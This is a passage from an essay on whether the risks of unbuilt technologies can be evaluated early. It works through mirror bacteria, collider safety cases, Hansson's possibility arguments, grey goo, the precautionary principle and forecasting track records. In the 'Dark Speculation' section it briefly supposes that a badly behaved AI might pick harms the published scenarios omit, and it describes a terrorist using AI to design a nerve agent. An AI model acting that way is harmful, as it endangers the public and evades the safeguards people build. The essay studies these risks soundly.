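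Adamala and colleagues had asked for a wide discussion, and some of them helped found a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to support it. Slides published by the National Academies list meetings planned for 2025 and early 2026 at the Academies, the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. A workshop gathers opinions but makes no binding decisions. Kamat's slides, for example, give one speaker's view, not a finding of the Academies. An article about the researchers who changed their minds still had the headline *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

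None of this gives a probability. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author of the *Science* paper, says in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there is too little information for a definitive estimate. Someone who wants a number can fairly say the evaluation failed.

But an evaluation only has to be good enough to guide a choice, and this choice is unusually easy because the world would lose little by never building a living mirror cell. Mirror molecules may make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without such a cell. Adamala and colleagues also considered whether safeguards would make the work acceptable. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but it might evolve out of that dependence, and a skilled person could engineer it away. They recommend that nobody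 make a mirror bacterium or a complete mirror genome, but they want no new restrictions on ordinary work with mirror molecules.

If mirror bacteria were the only way to cure a common cancer, the same evidence would leave the question open, and people would have good reason to demand a probability.

### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

The mirror-bacteria group used early evaluation to argue that a technology is dangerous. Physicists have also used it for the harder task of arguing that a technology is safe.

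The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started, people revived the old accelerator scare, this time about a "strangelet", a clump of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, splits this fear into five steps:

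1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Some strangelets with a negative charge are stable enough to last.
3. RHIC's collisions can make them.
4. A strangelet survives the knocks that slow it down in ordinary matter.
5. It then absorbs one nucleus after another until nothing is left of the Earth.

The disaster requires all five steps to be true, so firmly refuting any one of them shows that the collider is safe. Kent reports that most physicists found the theoretical arguments against steps 1 to 3 convincing. If those arguments were wrong, though, steps 4 and 5 would be plausible. The arguments could also fail together because of a single error about strange matter.

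Two groups of physicists therefore looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Fast particles from space have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and a group led by Wit Busza used this to put an upper limit on the risk from RHIC. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, whereas one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be slow and more dangerous. A second group, led by Arnon Dar, considered cosmic rays that collide in empty space. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow them, new stars would absorb them and then explode, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

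Both groups originally said these limits were reassuring enough by themselves. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disagreed. He multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the expected number of deaths. The table does this for the limits on a fast catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years, using the Busza group's revised figures.

| Limit | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
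|---|---|---|
| Dar group, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza group, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Busza group, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent stresses that these are upper limits, not estimates. The evidence is compatible with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current theory implies. But if a limit is meant to reassure people by itself, he thinks they should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent replied that people who are at all averse to risk should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as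 the certain death of the expected number of people.

He also found plain mistakes. Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, running it for 50 million decades would probably destroy the Earth. The first version of the Busza paper had weaker limits than the table and said that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

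Kent later guessed that this happened because the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a high risk, and so looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. Suppose the Moon has been through the equivalent of 100,000 complete runs of RHIC. If each run were almost certain to cause a disaster, the Moon would have had practically no chance of lasting this long. But if the risk per run were 1 in 100,000, the expected number of disasters would be one, and the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore cannot rule out a risk of that size.

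After Kent's criticism, the Busza group withdrew its reassurances and said it would not decide what risk was acceptable. It still considered the theoretical arguments strong enough, and Kent did not dispute that. He complained that the public and, as he understood it, the US government had relied partly on the first version.

Kent's own standard is very strict. British rules for nuclear waste tolerated a risk of about 1 in a million per year of killing a handful of people. He scales this up to the whole population and gets a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, or 1 in 10²² if the lives of future generations count too. He concedes that this leaves out the benefits of the experiment, which might justify a larger risk. A probability that small also seems very hard to establish, since the people doing the calculation sometimes make mistakes.

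### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that problem into a formula. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, it gives the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

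The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is 0.999 in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the number in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

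Ord and colleagues think that 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that the report is wrong. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These figures don't measure how often collider safety reports are wrong, but they make it hard to believe that the rate is anywhere near one in a billion.

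"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. A wrong unit in a calculation destroyed a Mars probe in 1999.

The Los Alamos laboratory's record shows that experts can judge a danger correctly without estimating its probability, and that their numerical predictions can be wrong. In the 1940s, its physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They gave convincing reasons why it could not, but no probability. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that the risk had been calculated at slightly under three in a million. According to Kent, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up. In 1954, designers at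 the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

The RHIC safety case also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. Anyone who looks for evidence that planets survive must live on a planet that has survived, so observers would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk at less than 1 in 10¹² per year. This was far below the Dar group's limit, so the safety case's conclusion held despite the flaw in its argument.

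P(X|not A) therefore matters a great deal, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. If it were 1 in 10 in the example, instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000; if it were 1 in a million, the total would be about 2 in a billion. These totals differ by a factor of 50,000, and the report's own calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who already finds the fear absurd will choose a tiny value for P(X|not A) and get a tiny total risk. The sceptics' complaint about ungrounded probabilities thus applies even in physics.

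Still, the formula shows that a second argument greatly improves an evaluation if it doesn't fail whenever the first one does. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments. Several theories imply that such a black hole would decay at once. If it did not decay, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If it were both stable and neutral, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or black holes of the same kind would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

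Ord and colleagues admired this but thought it was not enough. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a serious flaw is as low as 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster if there is a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%, and they saw no argument for such a low figure. They wanted further checks by independent teams, including one assigned to argue that the collider is dangerous. The three arguments also share much of their physics, so they too could fail together.

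Critics objected that nobody could drop a pencil if every action needed this kind of proof. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no known way for dropping a pencil to end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so.

The formula affects claims of danger much less than claims of safety. Suppose analysts estimate that a mirror bacterium would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 20% chance that their analysis is wrong and the bacterium is harmless. The risk falls only to 8%. Nobody has justified the 10% figure, but the calculation shows why a rough evaluation can be enough to advise against building something, while a safety report for a machine that might destroy the Earth has to be almost perfect.

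### Detailed stories and independent prices

Chemistry and astronomy limit what bacteria and colliders can do. Many technologies lack comparable limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI is one of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases like this, where analysts cannot even list the possible disasters.

The argument for early evaluation starts with an existing practice. US insurers have to answer an annual request for data about terrorism, and one such request described a hypothetical attack. A car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT goes off on a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, scattering radioactive caesium that the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the northeast. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for property damage, lost business and injured workers.

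Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent version of this exercise for AI. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent from cheap ingredients, makes it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. A separate group of underwriters, who set prices for insurers, would then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine these estimates with what is known from real events, publish the result, and write another story.

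If underwriters expect an event to happen once in 200 years and cause a $40 billion loss, it adds $200 million a year to expected losses. An analyst who studies only past events, but thinks of a quarter of such dangers on her own, misses $150 million of that on average.

The best part of the proposal is that it separates writing disaster stories from estimating their frequency. Writers of such stories tend to find their own work convincing, and Nordmann complained that people easily come to treat an "if" as a fact. An underwriter who had no part in the writing can read a terrifying story and still give it a frequency close to zero. A detailed story also shows where somebody could have stopped the disaster. In the subway case, a system that flagged the terrorist's request to the AI could have alerted the police before he reached the laboratory.

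The method provides no evidence that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is "no reality check" on an estimated loss when the event has never happened. They allow for errors in the losses but assume that these average out to zero, which nobody can check without past events. They also measure the ordinary analyst's mistake against the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the $40 billion event happens once in 20,000 years, the true expected loss is only $2 million a year, and the analyst who mostly ignored it was closer to the truth than the underwriters.

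The insurance precedent is also weaker than it looks. The insurers mainly had to estimate the size of the losses, which they could do because they know what buildings in Atlanta are worth and how many people work in them. They were not asked how likely the bombing was, which is the harder question and the one people disagree about most with AI. The detail in the scenario makes likelihood even harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is almost zero, so an underwriter has to price a whole group of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide which attacks belong in the group and make sure that none is counted twice.

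Some disasters will remain that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues group these under a Latin phrase meaning "God alone knows". Each new story moves one disaster out of that group, but nobody can tell how many are left. They warn that a team with many scenarios might become overconfident. Criminals could learn from the published stories, and a badly behaved AI might choose a kind of harm they don't include.

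Dark speculation therefore produces a list of dangers and a record of what a group of outsiders thinks of each, which help in deciding what to study and where to put a safeguard. We need to look at the record of forecasters to judge whether underwriters would be better than other people at guessing the frequency of unprecedented events, because underwriters' experience with car crashes and hurricanes cannot settle that question.

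### Does needing an evaluation make it possible?

Carpenter and colleagues also argue that evaluation is necessary. They say that firms or regulators will inevitably have to quantify the risks of AI, whatever form regulation takes, so rigorous methods are essential. A more general version of the argument is that society ought to mitigate catastrophic risks and cannot do so sensibly without evaluating them, so it has to try to evaluate them.

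This is a reason to attempt early evaluation, but it doesn't show that the attempt will succeed. A doctor who needs a diagnosis before treating a patient has good reason to order tests, but her need doesn't mean that a test for the disease exists.

A bolder version of the argument is that evaluation must be possible because sensible mitigation is possible and requires it. This is valid, but anyone who accepts the original argument for waiting rejects the premise that sensible mitigation is possible yet. The cases of mirror bacteria and colliders are much better evidence against their view than any argument that evaluation is needed.

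The weaker version can still justify a lot of work, because a cheap study can be worth doing even if the chance of a useful answer is small. People may also underestimate that chance. For example, most of the scientists who wrote about mirror bacteria did not expect to find a serious danger.

But studies can do harm if people trust them too much. In April 2003, years after the Busza group had withdrawn its reassurances, Brookhaven's website still linked to the original version of its study. Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculated the actual risk, to start the research long before the experiment, and to include experts who had no stake in whether it went ahead.

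## The view that mitigation can be sensible without a probability

Kent's advice assumes that somebody can calculate the risk. Hansson thinks nobody can do this for most future technologies. He would base decisions on a systematic study of the ways a new technology might turn out, rather than on a prediction of what it will do. So he accepts the evaluability premise, at least if evaluating means finding a probability, but rejects the conditional premise.

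### Two attempts at prediction

Two disciplines that began in the 1960s tried to supply the predictions, but Hansson (2010) argues in *Quelle démarche adopter, face à l'incertitude* that both fell short. One was technology assessment. In 1972 the US Congress set up an office to foresee the consequences of new technologies in time to limit the harm. The office published more than 700 reports before it was closed for political reasons in 1995. Hansson credits the assessors with bringing important questions into public debate, but says they could not foresee how technologies would develop and made more modest claims over time.

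One difficulty is that nobody can assess a design before it exists. Researchers have proposed a tiny device that cancer cells would trigger to release a drug, but nobody can judge its side effects until somebody works out the details. People also respond to technology in unexpected ways. Some take more risks once they have better safety equipment, and new customs can grow up around an invention. In 1879 an official of the British Post Office told the House of Commons that the telephone would see little use in Britain, which had plenty of boys to carry messages. He thought of it as a better telegraph, because people did not yet have the custom of talking by telephone. Technologies also disturb natural systems that people only partly understand, as when industrial chemicals damaged the ozone layer.

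The other discipline, risk analysis, calculates the probability of particular accidents. It works poorly for rare accidents, linked failures, and attacks by terrorists and hackers, who choose when and where to strike.

Many of these failed forecasts were about what people would do with a technology. The physicists who assessed RHIC had to predict only what happens when gold nuclei collide, not how people would behave. Hansson's evidence is therefore stronger against forecasts of a technology's place in society than against forecasts of a physical danger.

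### What safety engineers do

Hansson takes safety engineering as his model, since engineers were protecting workers long before anyone calculated risks in this way. If a process uses flammable materials, a safety engineer first tries to replace them with materials that don't burn, so that even an unforeseen spark can't start a fire. If the danger can't be removed, the engineer adds several barriers against it. A plant that handles hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, needs sound construction to prevent leaks, regular checks of the valves, an alarm with an evacuation plan, and a trained rescue team in case the other measures fail.

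Engineers also build in a reserve of strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load anyone expects. Part of the reserve is for things an engineer might calculate, such as heavier traffic or weaker steel. The rest covers mistakes in the theory, unknown ways the bridge could fail, and human error, for which nobody has a good probability.

Hansson's case for sprinklers in an apparently safe factory also applies to ships. He says a competent engineer fits lifeboats on an "unsinkable" ship even if analysts calculate that they are not worth the money. Ord and colleagues might reach the same decision by estimating the probability that the analysts are wrong, but the engineer decides without that estimate.

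The lifeboats are a good counterexample to the conditional premise if "evaluate" means "find a probability". But the engineer knows a lot about the harm, including that ships sink, that people drown, and that lifeboats keep them afloat. With a technology that hasn't been built, people may have only a list of things that could happen.

### Arguments from what could happen

Such a list encourages mere possibility arguments. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, describes a negative form, which says people should not develop a technology because it could lead to something terrible, and a positive form, which says they should because it could lead to something wonderful. Both were common in the debate about nanotechnology, where opponents feared mind control and enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and an end to major diseases. Hansson noticed that each side saw how uncertain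 the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of its own.

Some of these arguments are good. For example, it makes sense not to fire a revolver that is probably empty, because we lose nothing by not firing it. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might prove toxic after years of use. Stopping that research could mean losing a benefit, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

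The problem with such arguments is that people can invent them without limit. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. If every imaginable disaster or rescue counted, there would be endless reasons for and against every option. In practice, people would consider only the possibilities that someone happened to mention, or pick the ones that suited them. Hansson treats both habits as fallacies.

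### Five steps for sorting them

Hansson later set out a procedure for dealing with these arguments:

1. Look for possibilities that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make each possibility more specific, or to refute it.
3. Apply two symmetry tests, which look for an opposite effect and for another cause.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Look for the choice that people could defend in retrospect.

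In the test of alternative effects, one of the symmetry tests, people ask whether the same technology might just as plausibly have an opposite effect. Suppose someone opposes nanotechnology because it may lead to brain implants that control behaviour. The same research may lead to implants that let disabled people move and feel their limbs again. If the good effect is at least as plausible and important as the bad one, the original argument fails. Hansson adds that if the two effects are equally important, the argument against the research fails, but nobody has yet given an argument for it.

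The test doesn't always settle the matter. Insect-sized flying robots might attack people, but they might also gather intelligence that lets rival states watch each other reliably, which may make them less likely to fight. A critic can reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender can answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open, but thinks the test is useful because it requires both sides to spell out their assumptions.

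The test of alternative causes is whether the feared result is just as possible without the technology. For example, critics warned of a "nano divide" between those who have nanotechnology and those who don't. But almost any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever people would fund instead, so it is not a reason to stop nanotechnology in particular. The test also applies to promised benefits. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to desalinate seawater, but so might biotechnology. Until someone can outline how nanotechnology would do it, the hope is at most a reason to fund research in general.

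Hansson judges seriousness by asking whether an effect would be new, whether it would have limits in space and time, and whether it would interfere with a complex system in balance. A toxic dust that stays inside one workshop would rank low, while a lasting change to the atmosphere would rank high.

In the last step, people imagine each possible outcome and ask whether they could still defend their decision, given what they knew when they made it. A town that builds a flood wall and never has a flood can usually defend the expense, but a town that lost its school after ignoring its engineers' warnings would find its decision much harder to defend.

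### The machines that might eat the biosphere

The fear of self-replicating nanomachines is a good test case for the procedure. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler described a future technology for building things atom by atom, and warned that self-copying machines might get out of control. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) quotes this warning and suggests "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem, as a better name for what most people call grey goo. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the idea takes up only two paragraphs and a footnote in Drexler's book, but *Omni* magazine and other popular outlets quickly spread it.

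Possible losses from mitigation are also easy to find. If people gave up nanotechnology to be safe from grey goo, they might lose cheap solar energy and devices that destroy tumours.

The argument depends mostly on its scientific step. The disaster requires a machine that can copy itself, feed on whatever it finds outdoors, run without outside control, and multiply faster than anyone can stop it. It could take only days if the replicators doubled fast enough. Suppose a replicator weighs about as much as a bacterium, 10⁻¹² grams, and all living matter weighs about 10¹⁸ grams. A single replicator would have to double only about 100 times for its copies to outweigh all living matter, since 2¹⁰⁰ is roughly 10³⁰. That would take about four days at one doubling an hour, but more than eight years at one a month.

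Some ordinary bacteria can double in less than an hour, but they have not consumed the Earth, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. So someone has to work out what would limit a self-replicating machine. Freitas began this work by analysing how fast such machines could consume the biosphere and what physical traces they would leave.

In 2004 Drexler revised his warning in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They still thought the laws of physics allowed a runaway replicator, but building things atom by atom doesn't require one. Drexler (2004) explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that don't replicate themselves can do the job more simply and efficiently. Phoenix said that making a runaway replicator would take deliberate and difficult engineering and would not happen by accident. Drexler,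 who had raised the alarm, and Phoenix also complained that the scare diverted attention from more serious dangers. Nordmann later made a similar complaint.

Drexler was promoting the technology, so he had a motive for calming people down, but his argument doesn't depend on that motive. A manufacturer who has a simpler machine has no reason to build one that can escape and feed itself. This assumes that the simpler machine really is simpler, and nobody had built either kind. If grey goo can only be made deliberately, it belongs among the deliberate abuses that Drexler and Phoenix wanted people to take seriously.

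The revision also affects the symmetry tests. If grey goo is used as an objection to all nanotechnology, it has to be weighed against the lives that the same research might save. The risk might still outweigh those lives, since even a cure for cancer hardly balances the loss of the biosphere. If the objection is only to building free-living replicators, there is almost nothing to weigh against it, because people could have the benefits of nanotechnology without building them.

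The test of alternative causes is easier to misuse. Another possible cause of disaster weakens the objection to nanomachines only if giving them up would make that other disaster more likely. Mirror bacteria, for example, might also spread through the world's ecosystems, so the danger may not be specific to nanomachines, but that alone is no reason to ignore it.

Grey goo gets the highest score for seriousness because it would be new, worldwide, permanent and ruinous to a complex system. Almost any story about the end of the world would score as high, since whoever invents it can include all these features. The score is meaningful only for possibilities that have survived scientific scrutiny.

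In hindsight, people could probably defend a narrow rule against free-living replicators whether or not a disaster had happened. They would struggle to defend a ban on all nanotechnology if there had been no disaster and the ban had deprived them of a treatment for cancer. They would also struggle to defend having had no rules about such replicators if a disaster had followed Drexler's warning.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe designs that would fit a rule like this. A machine with a "broadcast" design gets its instructions from outside and cannot copy itself without them, while one with a "vitamin" design needs an ingredient that its surroundings do not supply. They think such designs make replication almost impossible outside a highly artificial setting. Adamala and colleagues distrusted a similar safeguard for mirror bacteria. Engineers may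 be able to prevent a machine from evolving a way around such a safeguard, but a determined builder could still leave it out.

### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers also have a rule, the precautionary principle, for acting before anyone has proof. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of it, and the versions differ a great deal.

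The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein calls this a truism, because people already wear seat belts without being sure that they will crash. He still thinks it is useful, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 survey agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" it is a problem. He would match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. This view contradicts the conditional premise only if "evaluate" means "establish with certainty", and few defenders of waiting would demand certainty.

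Strong versions go much further. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists drew up in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In the version Sunstein attacks, governments must regulate any minimally plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive.

Sunstein objects that this rule forbids everything. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, he says that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". For example, a new medicine's side effects may kill people if regulators approve it, and people who needed it may die if they hold it back. Both are possible risks to health, so the rule forbids approval, refusal and any compromise between them.

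Sunstein says the rule appeals to people because they notice only some of the dangers. They mind a loss more than a missed benefit, assume that nature is benign, and worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. A goo that consumes the world is also easier to picture than a cancer treatment that was never invented.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form does not demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. He values it for making firms research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed. This duty is reasonable for a pesticide company, which has a product to test. For a technology that nobody has built, whether the duty is reasonable depends on what the developer must prove. If developers must show that there is no appreciable risk, and the evaluability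 premise is true, they can never do so, and the principle would ban everything new.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel looks for a version of the principle that is neither trivial nor paralysing. He points out that the popular idea of ignoring any danger below a fixed level of evidence doesn't prevent paralysis, because the evidence that a precaution would itself cause harm may also reach that level. He instead requires precautions to be proportionate, which means they must meet two conditions, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it doesn't also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of two consistent precautions.

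Anyone applying the rule must first specify how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what to do. Suppose it requires governments to act against anything that scientists have good grounds to think could be catastrophic. Climate change qualifies, because many millions of people could suffer severely. Steel thinks a carbon tax does not, because estimates put its cost at 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which is large but not catastrophic. So the rule supports the tax without also prohibiting it.

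The same reasoning gives a sensible result for grey goo. A ban on free-living replicators is consistent because the ban itself threatens no catastrophe. A ban on all nanotechnology may also be consistent, but it has far greater downsides, so the narrow ban is better if it protects people equally well.

A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel counts the same danger more than once. Steel wants caution to influence the research, the choice of a decision rule, and the rule itself. If each of these doubled the weight of a danger, regulators would treat it as eight times as serious as the evidence suggested. The review also complains that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe, which matters for consistency. A loss of 3.5% of world output may not be a catastrophe, but a loss of 30% might be.

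### How much evaluation is left

Hansson and Steel do not use a numerical probability, but they still need judgements about what is likely. Much of what they recommend is a rough evaluation, unless "evaluate" means "find a number".

The test of alternative effects, for example, compares how plausible two effects are. Hansson foresees the complaint that this would bring probabilities back "through the backdoor". He answers that nobody has to rank the two effects, because the test also applies when people can't tell which is more plausible. But the effects then cancel out just as they would for someone who had given them equal probabilities. One might be a hundred times more likely than the other, and a little research might have shown it.

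Evaluating a past decision also requires judging how likely the harm was. The town can justify its flood wall because it had good reason to fear a flood. Spending the same money on a roof against meteorites would have been harder to justify.

If bare possibility counted as evidence, no precaution would satisfy Steel's consistency condition, because someone can always imagine a precaution leading to catastrophe. For example, a ban on replicators might provoke an engineer into building one in secret. Anyone who applies the condition therefore has to ask for a credible mechanism or some real evidence, and deciding what is credible is part of evaluating the risk.

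The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose proposal Steel discusses, would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when four conditions hold: nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, taking it means giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that almost any decision rule gives the right answer in such an easy case, so the case offers little help with harder ones. That is a fair criticism of a general theory of environmental policy, but a few decisions about unbuilt technologies come close to Gardiner's case. The world would lose little by never making a mirror bacterium or a free-living replicator, although a ban is sure to work only if everybody obeys it.

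Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, doubt that "proportionate measure" makes sense under real uncertainty, because nobody can say what would be proportionate to an unknown harm or what preventing it would cost. They observe that officials usually end up doing a cost-benefit analysis under another name. Their objection goes too far when people know something about the harm. For example, making a replicator depend on outside instructions is plainly a modest response to a threat to the biosphere. The objection is much stronger against expensive measures. A government might have to choose between spending $10 million and $1 billion a year on looking for secret replicator workshops. Steel's efficiency condition would favour the cheaper programme if both protected people equally well, but the government would want to know how much protection the extra $990 million would buy.

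## How far long-range technology forecasts can be trusted

Before paying an extra $990 million a year to look for secret replicator workshops, a government would want to know whether anyone will ever be able to build a replicator, how soon, and how much harm it would do. Someone could be good at one of these forecasts and bad at the others. Most arguments about whether people can make such forecasts rely on anecdotes, with optimists citing a few old predictions that look brilliant in hindsight and pessimists citing a few that look ridiculous.

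### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asked how much his employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for studies that had checked large numbers of old forecasts, and he commissioned a new study. He found it difficult to learn much from any of them, for seven reasons.

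Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a weather forecast had to be to count as reliable. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources with figures for other years but none for 2000, so they had to guess.

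Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if she gave each one a 50% chance, but badly if she gave each one 90%. Her score also usually has no baseline for comparison. Anybody can get a high score by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above 5 billion. A fair test would compare her forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, on the same questions.

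Few of these forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous long-range studies ever went back to check them. When one method seemed to beat another, the study's design almost never let researchers tell why. The old forecasts may also be too different in subject and method from the ones people need now.

Philip Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but it mainly covers shorter periods. In a study he published in 2005, experts chose between fixed answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. Some of his questions were about events 25 years ahead, but few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, so the results he called long-term were mostly for three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over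 that time, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the claim. Most questions in Tetlock's next big project were about events only one to six months ahead.

So people who favor waiting can argue that nobody has shown long-range forecasting to work, but Muehlhauser's review doesn't prove that it fails.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published a set of forecasts that is easier to score than most. Their book, *The Year 2000*, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list, as Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

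The experts gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good one that had come true, a 3 to something that hadn't happened yet, a 4 to a plain mistake and a 5 to an absurdity. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts passed. This pass mark is a bit odd, because a forecast would pass if four experts gave it a 1 and the other four said it hadn't happened yet.

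The best and worst grades went to forecasts in different fields. Three of the top four concerned communication and computing: cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts to the home. The other concerned uses for lasers. Two of the bottom four were about human hibernation. The other two predicted the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap, fairly effective defences against ballistic missiles. Eight forecasts are too few to give a success rate for each field. They do show that a forecast about a device's uses can fail even when the device already works, since nuclear explosives, like lasers, satellites and computers, existed in 1967.

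Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected that share of the innovations to arrive. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from odds of 1 to 5 to odds of 5 to 1, or chances between about 17% and 83%. So they must have given everything on the main list a better than 83% chance, which makes them very overconfident.

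Readers can correct for overconfidence in a forecast if they know how large it is. A reader in 1967 who knew that about half the predictions on such lists come true could have halved Kahn and Wiener's confidence and still learned something from their list. But she would have needed a record of similar lists to know how much to lower it.

### Two verdicts on the futurists

Two writers tried to compile a broader record of past forecasts in 2022 and came to opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky reached the favourable one in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). He was co-head of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection to this argument was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future.

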